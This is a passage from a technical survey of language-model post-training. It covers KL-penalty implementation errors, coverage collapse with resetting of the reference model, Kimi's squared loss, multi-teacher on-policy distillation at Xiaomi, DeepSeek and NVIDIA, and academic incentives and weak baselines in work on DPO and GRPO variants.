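| A | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
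| B | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The exchanged penalty is large when a policy gives little probability to the reference model's common responses. At $\beta = 0.5$, it therefore keeps A as likely as B, although B has the higher reward.

A second mistake is to add up a separate loss for each token. An early token affects which tokens can follow, and so affects the divergence later in the response. The summed loss leaves out this effect, so its updates follow only part of the true gradient.

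Tang and Munos say these problems might affect projects including Hugging Face's TRL and the Allen Institute's Open Instruct, as well as the published pseudocode for GRPO. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 math prompts, the policy stayed near the reference, and the second formula gave about the same reward at a given KL divergence as a correct implementation. They suspect the difference would matter in long runs that move far from the reference, but did not test this. When they instead trained a model of the same size to match a 70-billion-parameter one, the incorrect version made little progress.

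They take no position on whether the penalty is worth having, but their result weakens other evidence on that question. A team that turned off the penalty in GRPO and saw no difference may have been comparing no penalty with an incorrect one that was too weak to matter. The problem did not affect Olmo 3, which was trained with Open Instruct and released five months after their paper, because its builders had removed the penalty.

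### How training can lose the best response

Huang and colleagues give a new reason to keep a penalty if the reference model is updated during training. Three of them had worked on χPO, and coauthor Sham Kakade had co-written the 2002 paper on cautious policy updates that TRPO and PPO build on.

They measure how readily a model $\pi$ produces an optimal response. If $Y^*_x$ is the set of highest-reward responses to prompt $x$, then

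$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

$C$ is the average number of attempts needed to get an optimal response, so a model that finds one in every six attempts has $C = 6$. Best-of-$n$ sampling takes little compute with such a model, because 13 samples per prompt contain an optimal response more than 90% of the time. Ideally, reinforcement learning would also take little compute when the starting model is this good.

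They prove that it can be exponentially slow. The cause is that REINFORCE updates a response in proportion to how often the policy produces it as well as to how good it is. A small invented example shows the effect. The policy has one adjustable weight per response, and each update changes a weight by the response's probability times its advantage over the average reward, which is 0.83 here:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in weight, before the learning rate |
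|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 17% | 1.0 | +0.17 | +0.029 |
| Good | 73% | 0.9 | +0.07 | +0.053 |
| Bad | 10% | 0 | −0.83 | −0.083 |

The good response gains more than the best one because the policy samples it over four times as often. Probabilities must sum to 1, so a response becomes more likely only if its weight rises by more than the probability-weighted average, which is 0.036. The best response gains less than this, so it becomes less likely even though the average reward is rising.

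In this example the loss is slight. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt in which it is extreme. The starting model has $C \le 6$, yet before the policy gets within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, its coverage number grows to

$$C_{\pi_t} = \exp\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides constants. Demanding a quarter of the error doubles the exponent, which roughly squares the number. By then, the policy almost never produces the best response and gets almost no signal from it. The number of further updates needed to recover is at least proportional to this coverage number. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. The calculation uses exact gradients, so larger batches would not prevent it, and it holds for every learning rate up to 1/5.

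It also holds if training adds a KL penalty of any strength for leaving the starting model. A penalty weak enough to let the policy get within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward starts to pull the policy back only after coverage has collapsed.

The theorem's construction needs partial rewards, like the 0.9 above, which many RLVR runs don't use. With a single prompt and a reward of 1 or 0, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so it can't rise while that probability falls. Reward models, rubrics and judges give partial rewards, and so did Aryabhata 2's combination of accuracy and format. For pass-or-fail math, a similar loss could happen only across prompts, if improving on some made the model worse on others, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

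### Resetting the reference

The proposed remedy is to train in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ becomes the reference. The target for the round is the optimal policy under a strong penalty for leaving that reference:

$$\pi^*_{t}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}, \qquad \eta = 1/\beta$$

The policy trains until it is close to this target, and then the next round begins. If every round reaches its target exactly, the multipliers compound, so after $t$ rounds the policy is the starting model reweighted by $e^{t\eta r}$. In the three-response example, two rounds with $\beta = 1$ give exactly the same policy as one round with $\beta = 0.5$. Resetting therefore produces the same policy as a weaker penalty, but the best responses keep gaining probability along the way.

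The main theorem allows for imperfect rounds. If $C$ is the starting model's coverage number and training lasts $T$ rounds, the final policy falls short of the highest possible average reward by at most

$$\frac{\log(2C)}{\eta\,T}$$

With $C = 6$, $\eta = 1$ and a target error of 0.1, $\log 12$ is 2.48, so 25 resets are enough. The number grows only logarithmically with $C$, so a worse starting model with $C = 1{,}000$ needs 77. With a fixed reference, guaranteeing the same accuracy for $C = 6$ under this analysis requires $\eta$ of about 18, even when the penalized problem is solved exactly. Coverage can collapse when the penalty is that weak.

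The condition on each round is demanding. The policy's KL divergence from the round's target may be at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2 \log(eT)}$$

With $C = 6$ and $T = 25$, this is about one millionth of a nat. If every round meets this standard, the theorem also guarantees that, on at least 76% of prompts, every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did.

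The theorem does not cover how a real network could reach this accuracy, so Huang and colleagues also analyze specific algorithms, assuming that the policy is a softmax over fixed features and the reward is linear in the same features. Under these assumptions, a version of PPO without clipping needs a number of gradient steps proportional to $C/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the scale of the rewards. Halving the error takes about eight times as many steps, which is a large increase but far smaller than exponential growth would require.

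Because $C$ is an average, a few prompts that the starting model almost never solves can make it very large, and real training sets often contain such prompts. If the model solves 99% of prompts once in six attempts and the remaining 1% once in a million, $C$ is about 10,000. The number of resets rises only to about 100, but the bound on gradient steps grows by a factor of about 1,700.

In this account, a second PPO variant keeps the penalty and adds clipping only to stop responses with very large probability ratios from making the estimates unreliable, which reduces the number of samples needed. When the strength of the penalty matches the scale of the rewards, the theory's recommended range for the ratio of a whole response is 0.14 to 7.4, whereas PPO normally limits each token's ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2.

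### Kimi's squared loss

Huang and colleagues also apply the framework to the reinforcement-learning method behind Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2, two of the few leading models whose developers have described it in detail. In each round, the method minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,\ell_t(y) - [\,r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

over responses sampled from $\pi_t$. Here $\ell_t(y)$ is the logarithm of a response's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under $\pi_t$, and $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of $\pi_t$'s responses. Like IPO, it fits log-ratios to a target with a squared loss, but the target comes from observed rewards and the denominator is the latest policy. There is no explicit KL term. The log-ratio does the same work, because a response can move away from $\pi_t$ only as far as its reward justifies.

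Subtracting the average reward makes the method slightly conservative, so even a perfect minimum stays closer to $\pi_t$ than the intended target does. Huang and colleagues correct for this with shorter steps and more rounds. The number of gradient steps then grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many steps. They believe theirs is the first proof that a Kimi-style algorithm reaches the global optimum.

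Their version differs from Kimi's in two details. It uses ordinary gradient descent instead of K2's Muon optimizer, and it estimates the average reward from separate responses. A much larger difference is that the proof assumes fixed features, whereas a real network's features change during training. The proof treats each response as a single choice, although Kimi K2 also learned to work through tasks in many steps. The result covers the form of Kimi's loss and its moving reference, but gives no guarantee about the models.

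Online DPO, a related method, lacks this protection. It samples from the current policy but keeps the original model in the denominator. With observed rewards and a squared loss, it has the same optimum as training with a fixed penalty, and Huang and colleagues warn that it is prone to the same collapse.

### Guidance or explanation

Developers were resetting the reference before Huang and colleagues offered an explanation for why it works. DeepSeek described the practice in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, and the Kimi K1.5 and ProRL teams followed in 2025. Huang and colleagues published in 2026, cite all three, and say that their analysis recovers existing interventions and helps explain why they work. Their explanation may not be the one developers had in mind, since ProRL's developers reset the reference because the penalty was slowing training, which is a different problem from coverage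 collapse.

Huang and colleagues also recommend changes to common practice. Many developers take one to four gradient steps per batch and either omit the penalty or measure it from a fixed model. The paper instead recommends using a strong penalty measured from a recent policy, taking enough steps to nearly solve each round, and choosing the clipping limits and penalty strength together. If they are right, developers would also need to generate fewer batches of responses, which is often the most expensive part of reinforcement learning.

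So far, this advice rests on proofs for simplified policies and a simulation with exact gradients on a variant of the constructed problem. The theorem shows only that collapse can happen, so the success of Olmo 3 and UloRL without any KL penalty doesn't refute the advice. Both teams also trained from recent samples with small updates, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could keep a policy near its recent state. Still, given that success, the theorem alone gives builders little reason to change a working recipe.

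A convincing test would compare three training runs on partial rewards: one with a fixed reference, one with a reference that is reset during training, and one with no penalty. Each run would use the same number of generated responses. The test would also need to track results on prompts that the starting model solves only occasionally, because average reward can keep rising while the model stops producing its best responses to those prompts.

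## Distilling specialist models into one, 2026

By 2025, many builders had removed the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. In 2026, KL divergence was again central to training several open models, but it now measured how far a student model was from its teacher. Builders train several specialist models, then train one student to match whichever specialist suits the task. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method in January 2026 as multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), and DeepSeek and NVIDIA had adopted it by June.

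Distillation used to mean mainly compressing a large model into a small one. In MOPD, the teachers are often versions of the student model that have been trained further, and the aim is to combine the teachers' skills in the student. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, likewise say that distillation is often a way to preserve and transfer behavior between training stages.

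### How the student learns from its teachers

Engineers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations. They then train separate specialists, mostly by reinforcement learning, in areas such as math, coding, web search and safety. Finally, a single student answers prompts from every area, and the specialist for that area scores each token of the answer. With $\pi_T$ for that teacher and $c_t$ for the prompt plus all tokens before position $t$, the loss is

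$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_T(y_t \mid c_t)}\right]$$

This is the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$, because the average runs over the student's responses. Engineers often treat $\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$ at each position as a reward for that token alone. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 80%, the reward is 0.47. If the teacher gave it 5%, the reward is −2.30. GRPO, by contrast, rewards a bad step in a correct solution as much as the good ones.

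The direction of the divergence matters when the student can't copy the teacher exactly. Suppose that a problem has two valid methods, each two tokens long. The teacher writes AA or BB 49% of the time each, and mixes the methods as AB or BA 1% of the time each. An invented weak student picks its second token without looking at its first. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, averages over the teacher's responses and leads to a very different student:

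| | Teacher | Best student, forward KL | Best student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 49% | 25% | 96% |
| AB | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| BA | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| BB | 49% | 25% | 0.04% |
| Forward KL | – | 0.60 | 3.14 |
| Reverse KL | – | 1.27 | 0.67 |

Under the forward KL, the student learns both of the teacher's methods, but half of its responses mix the two, which the teacher almost never does. Under the reverse KL, the student rarely mixes the methods, but it settles on one and almost never uses the other. Fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers minimizes the forward KL, so it tends to produce the first kind of student. A student that could condition on its first token would match the teacher exactly under either divergence.

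### Results from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA

MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for each token. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, a slide presentation by Lambert and Timbers (2026), puts the number of specialists at about six. By default, Xiaomi adds an outcome reward, such as GRPO's advantage, to the distillation reward, which can train the student to outperform its teachers.

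Xiaomi tested the student on 12 benchmarks. On five, the student already matched or beat every specialist before distillation. On five of the other seven, it finished slightly ahead of the best specialist, and on the remaining two it stayed behind. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, its score rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the specialist's 74.2%. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, its score rose only from 42.5% to 45.4%, while the specialist scored 51.7%. Its creative-writing score fell from 90.1% to 86.2%. Xiao and colleagues also compared MOPD with reinforcement learning alone, on one math and one coding benchmark. That comparison did not include two simpler ways to combine specialists, averaging their weights and imitating their answers.

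DeepSeek had already trained specialists for V3.2. According to Lambert and Timbers, there were six, and the final model first imitated their outputs and then went through one GRPO stage on mixed tasks. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced the mixed stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers. It says this avoids the performance loss that often comes with merging weights or mixing tasks, but its account of the stage includes no ablation. The best evidence of DeepSeek's confidence in the method is that the company used it for its main model.

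NVIDIA published more measurements. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it trained more than ten teachers and distilled in two rounds, with some of the second-round teachers starting from the first-round student. The last column below shows how much of the gap between student and teacher the two rounds closed:

| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
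| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student outscored its teacher on Terminal Bench, especially on data-science tasks, and NVIDIA suggests the student had gained useful skills from the office-work teacher. It learned very little on the hardest academic questions.

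### Why laboratories train specialists separately

Several of the reasons for MOPD are organizational. Lambert and Timbers argue that reinforcement learning on math, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves one skill at the expense of another. Training a specialist in a single area is well understood, and separate teams can do it in parallel. NVIDIA had found that as it added training tasks, each batch contained only a few samples from each area. Xiaomi also values being able to add a teacher without rebuilding the rest of the process.

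NVIDIA developed its teacher models in parallel, many of them with their own fine-tuning data. As a result, they reasoned differently from the student, and distilling them directly worked poorly. The team therefore fine-tuned the student briefly on data like the teachers' before distillation. This warmup improved the student's final score on GDPval (46.7, compared with 35.3 without it) and BrowseComp (44.4, compared with 33.0), but added only 0.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The ablation doesn't include scores from after the warmup but before distillation, so part of the gain may come from ordinary imitation during the warmup.

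Other builders combined skills differently. The entries for the last three models come from Lambert and Timbers:

| Model | Specialists | How the builder combines skills |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | About 6 | On-policy distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 10 | On-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | More than 10 | On-policy distillation in two rounds |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | 3 | Imitation of the specialists' answers, then more reinforcement learning |
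| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | None listed | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general tasks, with distillation across stages |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | None listed | Joint reinforcement learning on text and images |

GLM-5 is an intermediate case, since *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the models trained with on-policy distillation. MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a lab can get the organizational benefit of specialists without merging them this way.

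The method continued to spread after June. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes distilling four specialists into the Super model, while Lightning had no such stage. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) applies the method to reading documents, with teachers built from a 4-billion-parameter model and a 0.8-billion-parameter student. *Micius-Flash* (2026) also reports four teachers, but uses the forward KL on the 32 tokens to which each teacher assigns the highest probability and groups all other tokens together.

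### The ancestry in imitation learning

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed the underlying problem in 2010. A learner that trains only on an expert's behavior sees only the situations the expert reaches. After one mistake, it is in an unfamiliar situation and more likely to make another. Their upper bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the task's length. For example, if a learner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it spends on average about 5 steps of a 100-step task off course, but about 370 steps of a 1,000-step task.

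DAgger, which Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, lets the learner act and then asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner trains on those answers and tries again. If the expert can recover easily from the learner's mistakes, the total error grows only in proportion to the task's length. On-policy distillation works the same way, with a language model as the expert. The shortcut of rewarding each token separately also resembles DAgger, which takes the situations the learner reached as given and corrects its choice in each. The argument depends on who generates the situations, so it also applies to *Micius-Flash*, even though it uses forward KL.

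Two papers from 2023 brought the idea to language models. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al.) trained students on their own outputs with a choice of divergences, and *MiniLLM* (Gu et al.) used the reverse KL. Xiaomi cites both, along with a 2025 post by Lu and Thinking Machines Lab. DeepSeek cites *MiniLLM* and the post. In describing its algorithm, NVIDIA credits the post, Xiaomi's report and the earlier Nemotron-Cascade 2. Adoption of the 2023 work is therefore documented. Neither Xiaomi nor DeepSeek cites Ross and Bagnell or DAgger, so any influence of that theory on their recipes was indirect.

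The algebra of RLHF describes the method too. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the KL-regularized objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

The reference model cancels, and the best policy is the teacher. But as with RLVR, this stage has no comparisons to fit, so the theorems about preferences don't apply to it. They could still apply to the training of some teachers. NVIDIA, for example, trained its chat teacher by RLHF with a generative reward model.

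Some developers have also brought back a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 includes a frozen copy of the student among its teachers, to limit drift on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar behavior. On prompts where the frozen copy is the teacher, the distillation term is the old KL penalty. Nemotron 3.5 Super gives a similar anchor a 10% share.

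### Unreliable teachers and noisy updates

DAgger depends on an expert whose advice is good wherever the learner ends up. A language-model teacher may give poor guidance when it has to continue text it would never have written. NVIDIA gives this as the reason for the small gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Its reasoning teacher had trained on about 40 billion additional tokens, largely written by DeepSeek's models. The student rarely produced reasoning of that kind for the teacher to reward, a limit similar to one in RLVR.

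The BrowseComp results fit this explanation. Xiaomi and NVIDIA both trained their search teachers by fine-tuning on examples, so the teachers may have used search strategies that the students seldom tried. Xiaomi's student closed 32% of the gap. NVIDIA's closed 10% without the warmup and 67% with it.

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. DeepSeek found that scoring only the sampled token made updates noisy and often unstable, so it compares probabilities across its whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To save memory, it stores each teacher's final internal state and recomputes the probabilities when needed. NVIDIA found that comparing more tokens brought no improvement and consistently did worse on some agent tasks. The OvisOCR3 team got better results by comparing several tokens, and suggests that the extra information helped its very small student.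 These teams used different models and tasks, so their results don't settle the question.

Oh and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting the average reward at each position, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. In distillation, that average is the negative KL divergence between student and teacher, so the training code can compute it without a value network. Suppose the student gives two tokens 50% each, while the teacher gives them 0.1% and 99.9%. The rewards are −6.21 and 0.69, with an average of −2.76. Subtracting the average gives −3.45 and 3.45, and the update is the same whichever token the student samples. In tests on small models, the method matched the accuracy of full-vocabulary distillation and cut training time by up to 58%.

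No released model is known to use that correction, but NVIDIA adopted another recent proposal. In the second stage of distilling Nemotron 3.5 Super, it smoothed the teacher's target with a technique it credits to a 2026 paper by Xie and colleagues on trust-region policy distillation. Academic work on the faults of on-policy distillation is growing quickly. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses its failure modes, and *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) examines its use for merging models after reinforcement learning. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that developers must also decide what to do when teachers from different areas conflict.

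The case for training on the student's own behavior is strongest for long tasks, where early mistakes have the most time to compound. Yet NVIDIA used single-turn samples for most agent tasks, in which the student writes only the next step and the earlier steps are already fixed, because complete runs varied so much in duration that they slowed training. For office work, NVIDIA took the earlier steps from a stronger model's runs. With such training, the student can't learn from the consequences of its own earlier mistakes, which was the problem Ross and Bagnell had identified. NVIDIA has not yet determined whether complete runs would work better.

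## What academic researchers are rewarded for and can afford

Researchers are now modifying on-policy distillation much as they modified DPO in 2024. Lambert tells students that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, yet "many papers continued to make minor algorithmic tweaks." One explanation is that academic publishing rewards such work. A new loss with a derivation and a higher benchmark score makes a complete paper, while a cleaned dataset, a well-tuned baseline or a negative result is harder to publish. This could explain why researchers wrote so many variants, but not why builders used so few.

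### How many variants there are

By mid-2024, the DPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library offered seven loss functions, and Interconnects reported that more were coming. Li tested 20 in 2026 and dates all of them except DPO to 2024, although IPO was already public in 2023. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four branches. Raheja and Pochhi, whose survey covers more than 50 papers, complain that the abundance of methods has left practitioners without clear guidance.

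These losses are easy to invent. Raheja and Pochhi write a whole family of them as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Psi\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference model and $\Psi$ is a convex function. Choosing $-\log\sigma(z)$ gives DPO, $(z-1)^2$ gives IPO with a rescaled $\beta$, and $\max(0, 1-z)$ gives a loss much like SLiC-HF's. Other convex functions give further losses, and a researcher can add a margin, a length correction or an imitation term to any of them.

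*What Broke & Why* similarly describes each variant of GRPO as GRPO with one or two of five parts changed. MC-GRPO, for example, compares each reward with the group's median instead of its mean, because the mean is noisy in groups of two to four responses. If each part had three alternatives, researchers could create 15 methods by changing one part and another 90 by changing two. Some of these changes fix real faults. S-GRPO, which favors correct answers from shorter reasoning, reportedly cuts output length by 35% to 61% without losing accuracy.

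The number of variants is therefore weak evidence about researchers' motives. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024) predicted that DPO would produce more models than any other method because it is simple and fits existing software. The same qualities make it easy to modify. Interconnects also points out that a new academic field tends to broaden at first, because many newcomers are making their first contribution.

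### What conferences accept

Major machine-learning conferences have accepted papers on many variants, including IPO, SimPO, Cal-DPO and AlphaPO. But they have also accepted *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which compares existing methods, and Geng and colleagues' paper on learning from weak preference data. The International Conference on Learning Representations also accepted *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, such as the claim that one training example can work as well as a full dataset.

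So reviewers do accept some comparisons, data work and criticism. But a list of accepted papers can't show how many of each kind they rejected. Comparing acceptance rates for papers of similar quality would test the claim about incentives directly.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that conferences discourage researchers from correcting errors and should open a track for refutations and critiques. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a roughly tenfold increase in less than a decade. Reviewers have only a few weeks to examine them. One researcher discovered that a new optimizer had beaten a badly tuned baseline. He thought the research community wouldn't value a paper about the error, so he described it only on Twitter.

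Schaeffer and colleagues also note that a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the original. This is weak evidence, since most follow-ups to a famous paper get far fewer citations than the paper itself. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes because little peer-reviewed evidence exists.

One of their examples, from preference training, is the formula that Gao and colleagues used for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling. It came from Stiennon and colleagues, and later work showed that it is only an upper bound. If a policy always gives the same response, the best of 1,000 samples is that same response and the divergence is zero, but the formula gives 5.9. The formula should be nearly right for long responses, which rarely repeat word for word, so the error probably doesn't change the main findings, though Schaeffer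 and colleagues know of nobody who has checked.

In 2026, NeurIPS made its reproducibility challenge an official track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* states that negative results and partial failures to reproduce a finding are as valuable as confirmations. Schaeffer and colleagues had wanted a broader track, because a result can be reproducible while the conclusions drawn from it are misleading. The new track came too late to affect most of the work on DPO variants.

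### Gains over weak baselines

Selective publication can make a field appear to progress even if every researcher is honest. Suppose that 20 groups each test a change that does nothing, and that chance gives their measured gains a standard deviation of 3 points. About three groups will see a gain of at least 3 points, and those gains will average about 4.6. If only these groups publish, readers see three methods that appear to work.

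Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that noise of this size is common. They tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and accuracy on small math benchmarks varied by 5 to 15 points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, but some of the papers they reviewed reported only one. Even averaging many runs can't remove the uncertainty from having so few problems.

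They then retested published models under the same conditions. Reinforcement learning gave little or no statistically significant improvement to small models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It helped pretrained Qwen math models more, but they often still scored below Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned models. The OpenReasoner-Zero model was a consistent exception.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning that had attracted wide attention on social media. Most reported scores for the starting model that were well below its official or independently measured scores. One claimed that random rewards raised a Qwen model's math score by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. In several papers, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. The training may mostly have taught the models to present answers in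 the expected format.

Chandak and colleagues chose popular papers, so their results can't show how common the problem is. The two audits also aren't independent, because Ameya Prabhu worked on both and the second uses scores from the first. Neither audit covers the DPO variants. The closest evidence for those is that Meng and colleagues suspected earlier papers had tuned their baselines poorly.

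Other areas of machine learning have had similar problems. Li compares the DPO variants with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In 2018, Mario Lucic and colleagues found that most GAN variants did not outperform the original in controlled tests. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2021 study that reached a similar conclusion about many algorithms in deep reinforcement learning. Incentives could explain why such different areas share this pattern, but so could the simpler possibility that small changes to a working method's loss usually have little effect.

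Researchers were also already complaining about research standards in 2018, when Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized machine-learning papers that fail to identify which change produced a gain or that use mathematics to impress rather than clarify. They argued from examples and did not measure how common these problems were.

### What academic groups can compute

Lack of computing power would limit academics even if conferences rewarded only careful comparisons. Meng and colleagues used a machine with eight GPUs for SimPO. Li used one or two per run and could not fully train a 7-billion-parameter model on the available hardware. The longest run in the scaling study by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours, which would take eight GPUs 17 months of continuous use. At the $3 per GPU-hour that Li paid, that run would cost about $300,000, whereas Li's entire study cost $705. These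 comparisons are rough because the GPUs were not identical.

That run was a research experiment, and companies rarely publish what it costs to train their leading models. Interconnects claimed in 2024, without citing a source, that post-training teams at most frontier labs get about half as much computing power as pretraining teams.

Compute also affects what academics study. Proving a theorem requires no GPUs, and some training methods use much less compute than others. In the Tülu 3 team's tests, one PPO run used about as much compute as 14 DPO runs. This difference gave academics a strong reason to work on fixed datasets, even though laboratories were already sampling fresh responses.

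But cost can't explain a shortage of careful comparisons between small models. Li's study was cheap, and adding enough repeated runs to settle most of its open questions would have roughly doubled the cost.

A fair baseline costs more than it may seem. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026) found that the best learning rate for DPO changes with model size and that good settings for one dataset don't carry over to another. The loss on held-out data is a poor guide to which settings are best, so researchers have to run the benchmarks. Trying five learning rates and four values of $\beta$ on three models and three datasets takes 180 runs for the baseline alone. At the average cost of a run in Li's study, they would cost about $530. With 8-billion-parameter models and full-size datasets, they would cost far more, although Mahadik and colleagues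 found that checkpoints from partway through training can help rule out bad settings early.

### One stage or a whole sequence

Another obstacle is that academics and laboratories study different things. A paper on preference training usually keeps the starting model and the data fixed, which is right if the aim is to isolate one effect. Geng and Lambert point out that in a laboratory, preference training is one part of a larger process whose parts are all changing at once. If four stages have three options each, there are 81 possible recipes, and an experiment on one stage tests three of them. The best option at one stage can depend on the others, as the Olmo team found when the weaker imitation checkpoint became the stronger model after DPO.

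The findings of Mahadik and colleagues suggest that this problem is even worse. If good settings depend on the dataset, a team that keeps changing its data has to keep retuning its loss, so it has reason to prefer a loss it already knows over one that might score a point higher. Researchers also need access to the later training stages to find out whether a gain lasts, and better publication incentives wouldn't give them that access. Open recipes such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 help by giving academics a complete sequence of stages.

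### Better data and slow adoption

The defense that theory aims to explain practice does not cover losses that their inventors recommend for use, and slow adoption is a weak explanation for the neglect of those losses. Zephyr-β appeared five months after DPO, Llama 3 used the imitation term of Pang and colleagues after three months, and Olmo 3 used delta learning after four. These are all successes, so they show only how fast a useful result can spread. Researchers applied on-policy distillation to language models in 2023, but it became central to several large open models only in 2026. χPO has been public for about two years and is easy to try, so lack of time probably doesn't explain its neglect.

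The importance of data is a stronger explanation. Interconnects observed in 2024 that popular datasets usually differ more in their effects than algorithms do. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO fixed and changed only the preference data. A smaller, carefully selected mixture called UltraMix outperformed larger individual datasets on a range of benchmarks. However, a study that uses the same learning rate and $\beta$ for every dataset may favor the data that suit those settings. Even so, a builder with limited time has good reason to work on the data first.

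On present evidence, the small and uncertain gains best explain why builders ignored most variants. Several controlled comparisons support this explanation, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Publication incentives are a plausible reason that researchers wrote so many variants and tested them against weak baselines, but the evidence for this is mostly anecdotes and the opinions of people in the field. For example, in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert complains of papers with "ridiculous benchmarks," including claims that a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4, and says nobody kept using the models from those papers. He adds that such papers can still be useful, because later work turns some of their ideas into methods for the best models.

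### Theorists inside companies

Company researchers wrote much of the theory, so the contrast between academia and industry is also too simple. IPO came from Google DeepMind, and researchers at Microsoft Research co-wrote the χPO and XPO papers. The DPO survey by Liu and colleagues has coauthors at Alibaba, which builds the Qwen models and funded part of the work. As far as public reports show, no released model was trained with χPO or XPO, despite the Microsoft coauthors. Company researchers publish at the same conferences as academics, and a company's research division may have little to do with the team that trains its products.

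Working close to a model's builders seems to matter more. Several of Pang's coauthors on the imitation term worked at Meta, which used it in Llama 3. The delta learning paper and Olmo 3 shared authors, and DeepSeek developed GRPO for its own models. These cases don't show how much was due to personal contact and how much to choosing a problem the builders already had. DPO, developed at Stanford, is the main exception.

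## What secrecy hides and how far influence can be judged

It is easy to trace how DPO went from a Stanford paper to Llama 3 because Meta published its training recipe. OpenAI and Anthropic were about as open in 2022, when OpenAI described InstructGPT and Anthropic described an assistant it updated every week. To judge whether theory influenced their later models, an outsider would need to know at least four things: the training objective, who or what wrote the responses, whether there was a KL penalty, and which algorithm updated the policy. Both companies withheld most of this information about their 2025 flagship models.

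### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

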